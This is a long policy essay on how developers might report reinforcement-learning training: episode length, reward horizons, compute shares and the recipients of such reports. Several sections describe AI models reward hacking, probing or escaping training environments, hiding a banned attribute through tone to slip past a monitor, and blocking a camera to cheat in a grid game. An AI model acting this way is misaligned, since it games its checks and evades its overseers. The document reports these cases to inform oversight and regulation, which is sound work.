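Anthropic's post of August 2026 shows that a developer could already fill in much of this form. After the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, the company paused its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape an environment, and adapted it so that training would not teach the model to evade it. Most RL then resumed, but some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or an updated classifier was ready. The log of changes would include all of these steps.

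The post also has material for other fields. It describes the reward hacks in the Mythos Preview run and the remedy. In February the company discarded three days of training, went back to a version of the model from before it had picked up the habits, and altered the environments. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and returned them to use only once they were fixed.

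The company also rebuilt its system so that every reward and environment must meet an agreed specification, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before being used in another training run. A developer with such a system already has most of the information needed for the form in a structured format. Smaller or less careful developers may not, and their first report would take substantial work.

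The post does not give the kinds of task in the mix, their shares of the computation or their reward sources. The 10% is a proportion of environments, so the faulty ones could account for much more or much less than a tenth of the training, depending on their size. The post also leaves unclear which kinds of work the higher-risk environments involved and whether the pause affected 1% of the RL or 30%.

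Anthropic's compulsory disclosure is very different. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, and Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists RL data as a type of text, described as "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning".

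## Writing the questions on episode length and horizon

The questions on rewards and environments do not cover how long the model worked on each task or how far back each reward was credited to earlier actions. A developer asked about these could answer with an average episode length and a discount rate, and an auditor could learn almost nothing from them even if both were accurate.

### Four ways to measure an episode

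Suppose Model M repairs a fault in a software project. It writes 100,000 tokens, takes 80 actions (such as running a command or editing a file) and finishes in 50 minutes. A skilled programmer would need about three hours. Each of these four figures is a correct answer to the question "How long was the episode?"

Tokens are the easiest measure of episode length to collect, because the training software already counts them. They also roughly track the computation an episode used, so an outsider can check them against the total computation. But a wordy model has longer episodes than a terse one doing the same work, and a rule must define which tokens count. The training method for web-search agents in *Glasseek* (2026) ignores tool output and the summaries the agent works from. A developer that left the same items out of its count would report shorter episodes. The simplest definition is everything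 the model generates, including private reasoning and summaries.

Actions matter because each one lets the model change something and see the result. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a turn of dialogue or a single web request as a natural step. But actions vary greatly in size. One command can list the files in a folder, and another can start a program that runs all night.

Clock time matters for supervision because staff can watch all of a five-minute episode but not all of a two-day one. Clock time also depends on the hardware. At 50 tokens per second, Model M takes 33 minutes to write its 100,000 tokens and spends another 17 minutes waiting for tests to run. On chips that generate tokens four times as fast, the same work takes 25 minutes instead of 50.

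The time a skilled person would need is closest to what most people mean by a long task, and it does not depend on chips or on the model's style. But someone has to estimate it, and the estimate can be misleading. For example, copying a thousand addresses into a form takes a person days but involves no planning. A developer could reasonably estimate this time for 50 tasks in each environment group, using broad bands such as "under an hour" and "one to five days".

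Researchers state episode limits in different units. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains coding agents that can take in 64,000 or 80,000 tokens at once and may summarise their work and continue up to three times, for a total of roughly 256,000 or 320,000 tokens. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests web-search agents with a limit of 60 tool calls. A reader cannot tell from these limits which agents could work longer. Every developer should therefore report episode length mainly in tokens, and add the number of actions and clock time for the longest episodes.

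### Why an average misleads

Suppose a sample of 10,000 Model M episodes has 9,000 episodes of 10,000 tokens, 900 of 100,000 and 100 of 1,000,000. The longest 1% of episodes contain 100 million of the sample's 280 million tokens, or 36%. But the median episode has 10,000 tokens and the mean is 28,000, and either figure alone would suggest that the model trained on short tasks.

The developer should therefore report how much computation went to episodes of each length. Assuming that computation is proportional to tokens, the sample could divide among Model M's four groups like this:

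| Group | Episodes | Tokens (millions) | In 10,000-token episodes | In 100,000-token episodes | In 1,000,000-token episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 220 | 112 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Computer use | 700 | 70 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 4,880 | 56 | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Conversation | 4,200 | 42 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 10,000 | 280 | 32% | 32% | 36% |

All the million-token work is in coding, which makes up 2.2% of the episodes. An auditor who saw only the mean would have no reason to test Model M on day-long programming tasks.

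The reported distribution can still be wrong if the developer counts pieces of episodes as episodes. *Traverse* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, points out that the software creates a new training sample each time a model fills its context window and restarts from a summary. If Model M had a 100,000-token context window and its developer counted samples, its 100 longest episodes, each a million tokens long, would appear in the report as 1,000 episodes of 100,000 tokens. A rule should define an episode as the whole attempt, however many times the model restarts.

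Restarts also affect how strongly an episode influences the model. The software can weight every episode, every piece or every token equally, which would give the 100 longest episodes in the sample 1%, 9% or 36% of the total weight, respectively. *Glasseek* corrects for the extra weight that an episode gets when the software splits it into many pieces, and Li and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting every token equally. Computation is still the best basis for the report because its meaning does not change with the method, but the developer should state which weighting it used.

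Long episodes are not always hard or ambitious ones. Wu and colleagues found that when a small search agent worked on difficult questions, its failed attempts used far more tokens than its successful ones and often exceeded its 32,000-token limit. An auditor therefore also needs to know the share of episodes that stopped only because they hit a limit.

### Discounting and the horizon

The training horizon can differ from the episode length. It is usually set by the discount rate γ, which makes distant rewards count for less.

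There is a rule of thumb for turning γ into a number of steps. If the model received a reward of 1 at every step, the total value would be

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 the sum is 100, the same as 100 steps at full value, so the horizon is about 100 steps. This is not a sharp boundary. A reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its face value, while one a thousand steps away counts for about 0.004%, as *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) calculates. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) offers a more exact measure, in which one chooses a small share ε of the total weight to ignore and calculates

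horizon = log ε / log γ, rounded up

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ε of 1%, the horizon is 459 steps. A developer could call the same training "100-step" or "459-step" depending on ε, so a reporting rule has to specify ε.

When γ is 1, later rewards are not discounted, so the whole episode counts. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all reinforcement learning software for language models sets γ to 1, and in many set-ups the only reward comes at the end of the episode. If a form asked developers for γ, most would answer 1.

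A lower γ changes behaviour. In *GEM* (2025), a small language model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The lower the γ, the fewer turns the model took, until it approached the optimal strategy of halving the range each time. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method Xiaomi uses, does not support this incentive, so developers who use it limit the number of turns instead. The limit partly replaces a discount rate, which is another reason to report it.

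Even with γ at 1, other settings can reduce the credit that early actions get for a final score. Li and colleagues add a second factor that gives a token less direct credit for the result the further it is from the end. A developer should therefore describe in words how earlier actions are credited for a reward, and give γ as one part of the answer.

### A long task in short episodes

Suppose a developer cuts a 500-step task into five episodes of 100 steps. The hidden tests run once, after step 500, and their result becomes the score for all five episodes. The developer can truthfully report an episode length of 100 steps, but the horizon is still 500 because the reward for step 1 depends on what happens at step 500. Training therefore encourages the model to prepare for the end of the task as much as one long episode would.

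Wu and colleagues train their search agents this way. They call each stretch between two summaries "an individual training episode", but an AI judge scores only the final answer, and every stretch gets that score. *ECHO* (2026), which uses a similar method, calls the numbering of the stretches "only bookkeeping". The practice is also used outside experiments. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, trained GLM-5.2 with Li and colleagues' method.

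*Traverse* instead trains the model only on the last stretch. An agent may succeed only because its final summary dropped misleading evidence, and rewarding the earlier stretches would then reinforce the mistakes in them. If both methods cut the 500-step task at the same points, both developers would report 100-step episodes and a γ of 1, but the horizon would be 100 steps with *Traverse* and 500 with the other method.

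To distinguish horizon from episode length, the question should have the developer measure the distance between each action and the event that decided its reward, such as a test run or a person's rating, and report the longest distance.

| Design for a 500-step task | Episode length | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| One episode, scored at the end | 500 | 500 |
| Five episodes, all scored on the final result | 100 | 500 |
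| Five episodes, each scored on its own part | 100 | 100 |
| Five episodes, of which only the last is used for training | 100 | 100 |
| One episode, with each step scored at once by an overseer who looks ahead | 500 | 1 |

If γ is below 1, the developer can ignore events whose reward is discounted to less than 1% of its undiscounted value. This cutoff gives the 459 steps calculated above.

### Memory between episodes

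The gap can also extend from one episode into the next. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model up to three attempts at the same task, such as a game of Minesweeper. After a failed attempt, the model wrote a reflection, and it began the next attempt with that reflection and a record of what it had tried. Rewards from later attempts also counted towards earlier ones, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt back, so success on the third attempt gave the first one 36% of the reward.

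The aim was to teach the model to explore first and succeed later. The method beat ordinary RL by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. If each attempt took 30 steps, the longest gap would be 90 steps, but a form that counted only to the end of the episode would record 30. *MAGE* (2026) goes further by basing the reward on how much the model improved since the previous episode.

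A developer should therefore report whether later scores count towards earlier episodes, and anything that passes from one episode to another, including notes, files and changes to a shared system. The developer should also report notes from other copies of the model, since *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes training in which several agents share what they have learned.

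An agent can learn to act over a longer horizon than any training setting suggests. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a game in which an agent plays each round against its own past choice. Defecting raises its reward in the current round, while cooperating raises its reward in the next. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the agent should always defect, and agents with ordinary training generally did. They then trained a population of agents, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. This selection favoured agents that did well over many rounds, and some learned to cooperate with their future selves.

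Moving agents between copies of the game removed the effect, but the same method failed in a simulation of news recommendations. A company that trains several versions of a model and keeps the best performer applies a mild form of the same selection. It should report how it chose that version and how long the tests it used to choose lasted.

### Long episodes with a short horizon

The last design in the table above has a long episode and a one-step horizon. It corresponds to Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind. MONA adjusts each action only according to its own score:

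score for an action = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later in the task, made without waiting to see what happens. The overseer may be a person or an AI model. The model being trained can still learn to prepare for later steps, but mainly in ways that the overseer can understand and expects to help.

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the model had two steps, writing tests and then writing code. Ordinary RL produced a model that repeated one trivial test, with an empty list as the input, and then wrote code that always returned an empty list. It scored well in training but badly on proper tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but better on the held-back tests.

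In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to pass on nationality through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, this model's decisions became much worse, while the MONA model's results barely changed.

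The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a simple grid game with episodes of up to 50 steps. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect twice the reward. The agent did not learn this trick with a one-step horizon, but the trick became more likely as the researchers lengthened the horizon. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data that the researchers had released for a version with a neural network. Ordinary RL led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA led to no cheating.

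A drawback of MONA is that the model does not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to leading players but later proved brilliant. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems. MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers.

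The protection depends on the overseer actually predicting the outcome. One variant of the loan task based approval on what happened when a frozen model finished the task. The cheating came back, because the model learned to hint at nationality in a way that influenced the frozen model's decision. In the reporting form, the event that decides the reward must therefore include anything that happens when the developer runs the task forward, even with another model.

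Later work has not settled whether a simple learned overseer would be good enough. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect overseer in Camera Dropbox with simple predictors trained on earlier episodes. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original. It was trained for about 1,500 steps, while the original was trained for around a million, and an agent that rarely succeeds has few chances to cheat. Both language-model tasks in the original study had only two steps, so the evidence that MONA works over long episodes comes from a small grid environment.

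### The questions and Model M's answers

These questions apply to each environment group, alongside those on its reward source. The answers for two of Model M's groups are below.

| Field | Question | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | What share of the group's RL computation went to episodes of up to 10,000 tokens, 10,000 to 100,000, 100,000 to 1,000,000, and more? | 0%, 11%, 89%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
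| Longest episodes | How many actions and how much clock time did they take? How long would a skilled person need? | 700 actions, 9 hours; one to five days | 5 answers, 4 minutes; under an hour |
| Limits | What limits applied, and what share of episodes hit them? | 1,000,000 tokens; 45% | 20,000 tokens; 0% |
| Weighting | Did every episode, piece or token count equally? | Every token | Every token |
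| Reach of the reward | How did a score affect earlier actions? | The final test result counts fully for every action (γ = 1) | Each answer's score counts only for that answer |
| Longest gap | What was the greatest distance between an action and the event that decided its reward? | 1,000,000 tokens, 700 actions, 9 hours | 2,000 tokens, 1 answer, 1 minute |
| Memory | What passed between episodes, and did later scores count towards earlier episodes? | Nothing; the developer resets the files each time | Nothing |

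One further question, on how the developer chose between versions, needs a single answer for the whole model.

An auditor would be interested that 45% of the episodes in the coding column stopped because they reached the limit. The limit affected their length as much as the tasks did. If the developer raised it for the next model, the horizon would grow even if the rewards and environments stayed the same. The conversation column is closer to MONA, with episodes of 10,000 tokens and a horizon of one answer.

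### Could a limit on horizon use these answers?

Suppose a legislature banned rewards that depend on anything more than 100,000 tokens after the action. An official could apply this rule directly to Model M. Its coding training would break the rule, and the episodes over the limit used 89% of the coding computation, or 36% of the computation for all the model's RL. Its computer-use training would narrowly comply. Cutting each coding task into ten pieces would not bring the coding training into compliance, because the gap between an action and the last event that affects its reward would still be a million tokens.

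Other loopholes in the rule are harder to close. A model can use a 20-token command to start a program that runs for two days, so a limit in tokens alone would allow very long plans. The official would also have to check clock time. A developer could also train an overseer on how past episodes turned out and use its predictions as instant scores. The gap would then be one step, even though the scores would reflect information about distant outcomes. The developer would have to say how it trained the overseer when answering the question on reward sources.

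Choosing the number is harder. Farquhar and colleagues expect longer horizons to generally allow more reward hacking, but they could not prove it. They also give a small counterexample to the related assumption that looking further ahead always earns more reward. In their example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, one that looks two steps ahead loses 91, and one that looks three steps ahead earns 91 again. A model may also develop goals that reach beyond its horizon. *Scheming AIs* treats this as a separate possibility, in which the goals arise without any pressure from training to look that far.

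The figures on hacks would not determine the number either. Model M cheated most often in coding, less often in computer use and least often in mathematics. This order matches the length of the horizons, but the groups also differ in their tasks, graders and how easily the developer could spot cheating. To isolate the effect of the horizon, a developer would have to train on the same tasks twice, once with the final score counting towards the first action and once without.

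## Writing the questions on computing power

The form also needs a figure for how much RL a model received, because a reward or a horizon matters more if it shaped a large part of the training. Developers can report the share of training computation that went into RL, but the form has to specify what to count. Model M's developer could truthfully answer 27%, 40% or 57%, depending on what it included.

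### What RL spends computation on

In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divide RL computation into generating rollouts, running graders and updating weights. Grading uses almost no computation when a program checks the answer, but it can use a noticeable part of the budget when the grader is a language model. They trained small models on mathematics problems with a fixed budget for each comparison. With simple automatic checks, a model of 3 billion parameters earned the highest reward when about 72% of the budget went to updates. When a model of 7 billion parameters judged the smaller model's reasoning, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because the judge used computation. These percentages may not hold for large models. But two runs with the same total can be quite different kinds of training, and Wilhelm and Kao recommend reporting the parts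 along with the total.

Environments such as a copy of a software project or a replica online shop run mostly on ordinary processors and perform few operations compared with a language model. They can still leave expensive AI chips idle, for example while tests run, so they add more to hardware time than to the operation count.

Developers also use computing power on experiments and failed runs that never become a product. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of all chip-hours and 91–93% of those for RL, or 10 to 13 chip-hours for each one in a final RL run. Commercial developers also seem to use most of their research computing power outside final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D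 compute spending*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's.

If all of this were counted, the total would be several times larger and would reflect the company's research programme more than the model. Abandoned RL runs are still worth reporting on a separate line, since a developer often abandons a run because the model has learned an unwanted behaviour, as when Anthropic discarded three days of training.

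### Operations per token

A language model computes mainly by multiplying numbers by its weights and adding up the results. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and the weights in use are called the active parameters. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) counts as two operations. Reading or generating a token therefore takes about two operations per active parameter.

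Training takes more computation because the software runs the text through the model, at 2 operations per parameter, and then works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about 4 more. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the total of 6 to convert RL into the amount of ordinary training that would take the same computation.

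Model M has 5×10¹¹ active parameters, so

- generating or reading a token costs 2 × 5×10¹¹ = 10¹² operations
- training on a token costs 6 × 5×10¹¹ = 3×10¹² operations

Model M's rollouts used 1.0×10²⁶ operations, enough to generate 100 trillion tokens. Its RL updates used 1.2×10²⁶, enough to train on 40 trillion. If the software trained on each token only once, it discarded 60% of the tokens generated, perhaps because the attempts at some tasks had all passed or all failed. In total, the RL used as many operations as ordinary training on 80 trillion tokens, compared with 100 trillion in pre-training.

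### Three shares for one model

The table shows where Model M's operations went, in units of 10²⁶. Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Generating text is usually less efficient than training, so the example assumes that training steps run at 40% of peak and everything else at 10%. Dividing the operations by this percentage gives the chip time, measured as the operations the chips could have done at full speed in that time.

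| Part of training | Operations | Share of peak speed | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 3.0 | 40% | 7.5 |
| Synthetic data | 0.3 | 10% | 3.0 |
| Other post-training | 0.3 | 40% | 0.75 |
| RL: rollouts | 1.0 | 10% | 10.0 |
| RL: graders | 0.2 | 10% | 2.0 |
| RL: weight updates | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | | 26.25 |

The three answers follow from these figures:

- All operations: (1.0 + 0.2 + 1.2) / 6.0 = 40%
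- Weight updates only: 1.2 / (3.0 + 0.3 + 1.2) = 27%
- Chip time: (10.0 + 2.0 + 3.0) / 26.25 = 57%

The rule should count all operations. Counting only updates leaves out half of Model M's RL computation, and the answer would stay at 27% even if the developer generated twice as many rollouts and trained on the same number.

Chip time has a different fault because it depends on engineering. If better software let the chips generate text at 20% of peak instead of 10%, RL's share would fall from 57% to 48% with no change to what the model practised. Outsiders also cannot estimate chip time well. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15–35% of peak in pre-training and 5–20% in RL, although their appendix gives 1–10% for RL. If RL runs at 5–20% and every other stage at 15–35%, RL's share of Model M's chip time could be anywhere from 33% to 82%. The developer can report the hours from its logs.

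Those hours are useful as a second figure because operations alone can give a misleading idea of the resources a run uses. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained with RL on about 18.7 billion tokens. By the formulas above, the updates took about 3.6×10²¹ operations, and generating the same tokens would have taken a third of that. Yet Morrison and colleagues found that generating rollouts used 87% of the energy for this model's own post-training, and that the chips doing the updates were idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts.

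### How the European Commission counts

The European Commission (2025) explains how to count training computation in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The count matters most at 10²⁵ operations, because above that level the AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and gives its provider the extra duties of Article 55.

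For this threshold, the general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data that is not public, even data the provider later discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the computation for all 100. Providers do not have to count computation used to test the model, run experiments that only taught the staff something, or train separate reward models.

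The annex doesn't mention rollouts, but they almost certainly count towards the threshold, because a rollout is text that a model generates for use in training, and the general rule covers it too. Running a grader almost certainly counts under the same rule, since the exclusion covers only the training of a reward model. When an AI model reads a transcript, its computation counts if it changes the score, but the provider can leave the computation out as diagnostic if the model only alerts staff.

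It is less clear whether rollouts count for models that are not among the most advanced. For these, the Commission counts only computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". A rollout affects the weights through its score, and a provider could argue either way about whether that contribution is direct.

Providers may use any estimation method, and the annex describes two common ones. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other is the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens, which works for pre-training but misses much of the computation used in RL. Model M's training steps covered 150 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 4.5×10²⁶ operations. It leaves out the 1.5×10²⁶ operations used for rollouts, graders and synthetic data.

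Providers may be wrong by up to 30% of their estimate, as long as they document their assumptions. If Model M's developer left the computing power for all rollouts and graders out of its estimate, it would report 4.8×10²⁶. The true figure is 25% higher, so the error would be within the margin. That margin is reasonable for deciding whether a model passes a threshold, but it is too wide for reporting the share of computing power used for RL.

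### Later modification by another company

When the original provider continues to train a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new computation to the old. Under an indicative test, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for the most advanced models and a third of 10²³ for others.

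Suppose another company gives the finished Model M a second round of RL as large as the first. If all operations count, the company adds 2.4×10²⁶, more than a third of Model M's original 6.0×10²⁶, and becomes a provider. If only weight updates count, in both the original training and the new round, it adds 1.2×10²⁶, less than a third of the original 4.5×10²⁶, and does not become one. Model M is far above 10²⁵, so the broader count should apply. For a model a hundred times smaller, the Commission's narrower measure applies, and the company could argue that it has no duties.

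### California's threshold

The California Legislature counted RL towards SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but set no method for counting it. The method can determine whether the law covers a model. For example, the developer of a second imaginary model, Model N, used 0.7×10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 0.5×10²⁶ for RL. The total is 1.2×10²⁶, so the model passes the threshold only because RL counts. If its RL divides up like Model M's, 0.25×10²⁶ of those operations went into weight updates. Counting only that part of the RL would bring the total down to 0.95×10²⁶, and SB 53 would not apply.

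The natural reading of SB 53 is that computing power used for rollouts counts, because RL cannot take place without them, but neither California nor the Commission says so. In Europe, the answer would not change Model N's status, because its pre-training alone used seven times the computing power of the Commission's threshold.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines (10²⁵ threshold) | SB 53 (10²⁶ threshold) |
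|---|---|---|
| Weight updates in RL | Counts | Counts |
| Rollouts | Not named; almost certainly counts | Not named; probably counts as part of RL |
| Running AI graders | Not named; counts under the general rule | Not named; probably counts as part of RL |
| Training a reward model | Need not count | Not named |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless public | Not named |
| Failed experiments | Need not count | Not named |
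| RL by another company | A separate test, at a third of the original | Counts towards the model's total |
| Permitted error | 30% | None stated |

One sentence in each set of rules, naming rollouts and graders, would settle the main doubt.

### Published figures

Few developers have published anything that resembles an RL share, and those that have count different things.

| Model | Published | Figure | What it counts |
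|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Zero | 2025 | 3.75% of pre-training | RL, compared with pre-training only |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | 9 February 2026 | More than pre-training | All post-training, compared with pre-training of the underlying model |
| Olmo 3 32B Think (Allen Institute for AI) | May 2026 | About 8% of chip-hours and 6% of energy | RL and a short stage of preference training, as a share of the final runs |
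| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 18 May 2026 | 85% | "Additional training and RL", as a share of the total |

The Olmo percentages come from dividing the totals that Morrison and colleagues report. Rollouts alone made up about 5% of the energy.

The 85% in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* is easy to misread as the share of computation spent on RL. Like its predecessor, Composer 2.5 builds on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor continued pre-training that model before applying RL on a large scale. If Cursor did the same for Composer 2.5, the 85% includes both stages, and RL could account for most of it or less than half. The figure suggests that Cursor used about 5.7 times as much computation as the original training of Kimi K2.5, far more than the third at which the Commission would expect Cursor to become a provider.

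OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published the share of computation used for RL in any of their 2026 models. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimate how much companies spent on final training runs but do not separate out RL. Another Epoch AI article, on the cost of running models, describes the data on scaling up RL as "thin". Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence whether RL takes a tenth of the computation or most of it for the models that matter most to a regulator.

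### The fields

The form could define the RL compute share like this:

> The RL compute share is the number of operations used for RL, divided by the number used for all training of the model. The RL count includes generating rollouts (even those later discarded), running AI graders and updating weights. The total includes pre-training, generating synthetic data that is not public, and any training that another company did on the model. The developer counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and reports abandoned runs separately.

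The fields follow from this definition, with Model M's answers in units of 10²⁶ operations.

| Field | Question | Model M's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total | How many operations did all training use? | 6.0 |
| Split by stage | How many went into each stage, and how many into each part of RL? | Pre-training 3.0; synthetic data 0.3; other post-training 0.3; RL 2.4 (rollouts 1.0, updates 1.2, graders 0.2) |
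| Split by environment group | How many RL operations did each group use? | Coding 0.96; computer use 0.60; mathematics 0.48; conversation 0.36 |
| Hardware time | How many hours did each type of chip spend on each stage, including idle time? | Hours from the developer's scheduling logs |
| Method of counting | Did the developer measure the operations or use a formula? What did it assume, and how large is the likely error? | 2 operations per active parameter for each token generated or read, 6 for each token trained on; token counts from logs; error under 10% |
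| Other companies' training | Which part of the total did another company carry out? | None |
| Outside the total | Which RL runs did the developer abandon, and why? | One run of 0.1, abandoned because the model was exploiting a faulty test |

The developer should give the absolute figures as well as RL's share of the total, because the share can fall while the amount of RL grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* calculates that the best share for RL first rises and then falls as the total budget increases. If Model M's successor used 30×10²⁶ operations, 9×10²⁶ of them for RL, the RL share would drop from 40% to 30% even though the computing power used for RL had almost quadrupled.

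The split by environment group should show rollouts and updates separately, for the same reason as the split by stage. Suppose a group of very hard tasks used 3% of the RL computation, almost all of it on failed rollouts that the software discarded. If the developer counted only updates, the group would fall below the 1% threshold and be left out, while counting all operations would include it but exaggerate its effect on the model. With both figures, an auditor can see that the developer tried to teach the model these tasks and mostly did not succeed.

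Reporting requirements need a separate instruction for RL on a product already in use. Cursor also trains Composer on its customers' real sessions, using their reactions as rewards, and releases an improved version several times a day. The rollouts are work that Cursor would have done for its customers anyway. Counting them could produce an enormous RL share, while leaving them out could make continuous training look trivial. The simplest solution is to include the updates and any grading in the RL total and report the customer sessions separately. The developer would also have to state the date up to which it counted, since the total grows every day.

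## Deciding who receives the report and when

The form now has 26 questions, and the developer answers 17 of them separately for each environment group. Model M's developer, with four groups, would give 77 answers. Publishing them all would give competitors much of its training recipe, but sending them only to the government would leave customers and researchers knowing no more than they do today. The rule therefore has to specify who receives each answer and when.

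### Five possible readers

Publication would help researchers most, because they could compare the rewards and horizons of many models with how those models behave. Publishing answers to fixed questions would also give developers less discretion over what to disclose. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, conceded in September that in the company's long published reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a remark that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights.

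Competitors can read a public report, and it could also end up in the web text that developers use to pre-train later models. Højmark and colleagues found that a model can adapt its behaviour to documents about what graders reward. Future models might adapt to published grading criteria in the same way. This is a conjecture, since the researchers trained on documents written for the experiment, but it is a reason to keep exact criteria off the web.

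Only a regulator can compare developers, notice that two of them bought the same faulty environment, and open an investigation. But one office would hold the training details of every leading company, which would make it a target for spies. Freedom-of-information requests are a smaller danger, since the law can protect the reports. California exempted its confidential summaries on internal use from its public records law, and Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets.

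An accredited auditor can look at the logs behind the answers, but it sees one client at a time, the client usually pays, and the contract limits the scope of the audit. An auditor that also works for a competitor could leak secrets.

While a training run is still going, evaluators who work inside the company can question the engineer who built a grader. Leaks are less likely because the material stays on the company's systems. But the company chooses these evaluators, and they cannot order it to change anything.

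Firms that build on the model need only a few of the answers. The maker of a coding assistant based on Model M would want to know that the model learned to recognise test inputs, because it could then keep its own tests hidden from the model. It would also want to know that no training episode exceeded a million tokens, but it would not need to know how the computing power was split. A popular model has thousands of business customers, some of them competitors, so a developer should assume that anything it tells them will become public.

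### Trade secrets and hostile states

The trade-secret objection is strong for some fields of the form and weak for others. A competitor that read Model M's full form would learn its RL share, how much of its coding computation went into million-token episodes, and which companies sold the environments. It could then copy those choices without paying for the experiments behind them. It would gain almost nothing from learning that a grader could read the model's private reasoning in some episodes, or that the model had fooled a checker.

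Anthropic's practice supports this distinction between readers. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that information about computing power and training is too commercially sensitive to publish, so it shows this information to outside evaluators instead.

The public may then see very little. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to its internal data. The data included measures of RL and the computing power spent in each area of training, according to a German reprint of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions, but warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement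 far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger that METR was worried about. That is a good reason to keep the exact split of computing power private, but a poor reason to hide a list of the rewards that a model exploited, because other developers could use the list to avoid the same faults.

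Hostile states could also steal reports from a regulator. The reports contain no weights, code or tasks, so a thief would get much less than by breaking into a developer's own systems, but a single theft would yield information about every developer. The most easily copied items, such as the full criteria for AI graders, could therefore stay on the developer's premises, where officials and auditors could read them.

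### Cost, free speech and staff

Startups dispute that the $500 million revenue limit in the state laws spares them the burden, according to an article in Lawfare. Revenue is a poor test for an RL form, since a company with modest sales can do a great deal of RL on someone else's model. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations of RL would be a better test. Model M's RL is 24 times that threshold, while the RL for the larger Olmo 3 model, from a nonprofit, is about two thousand times below it.

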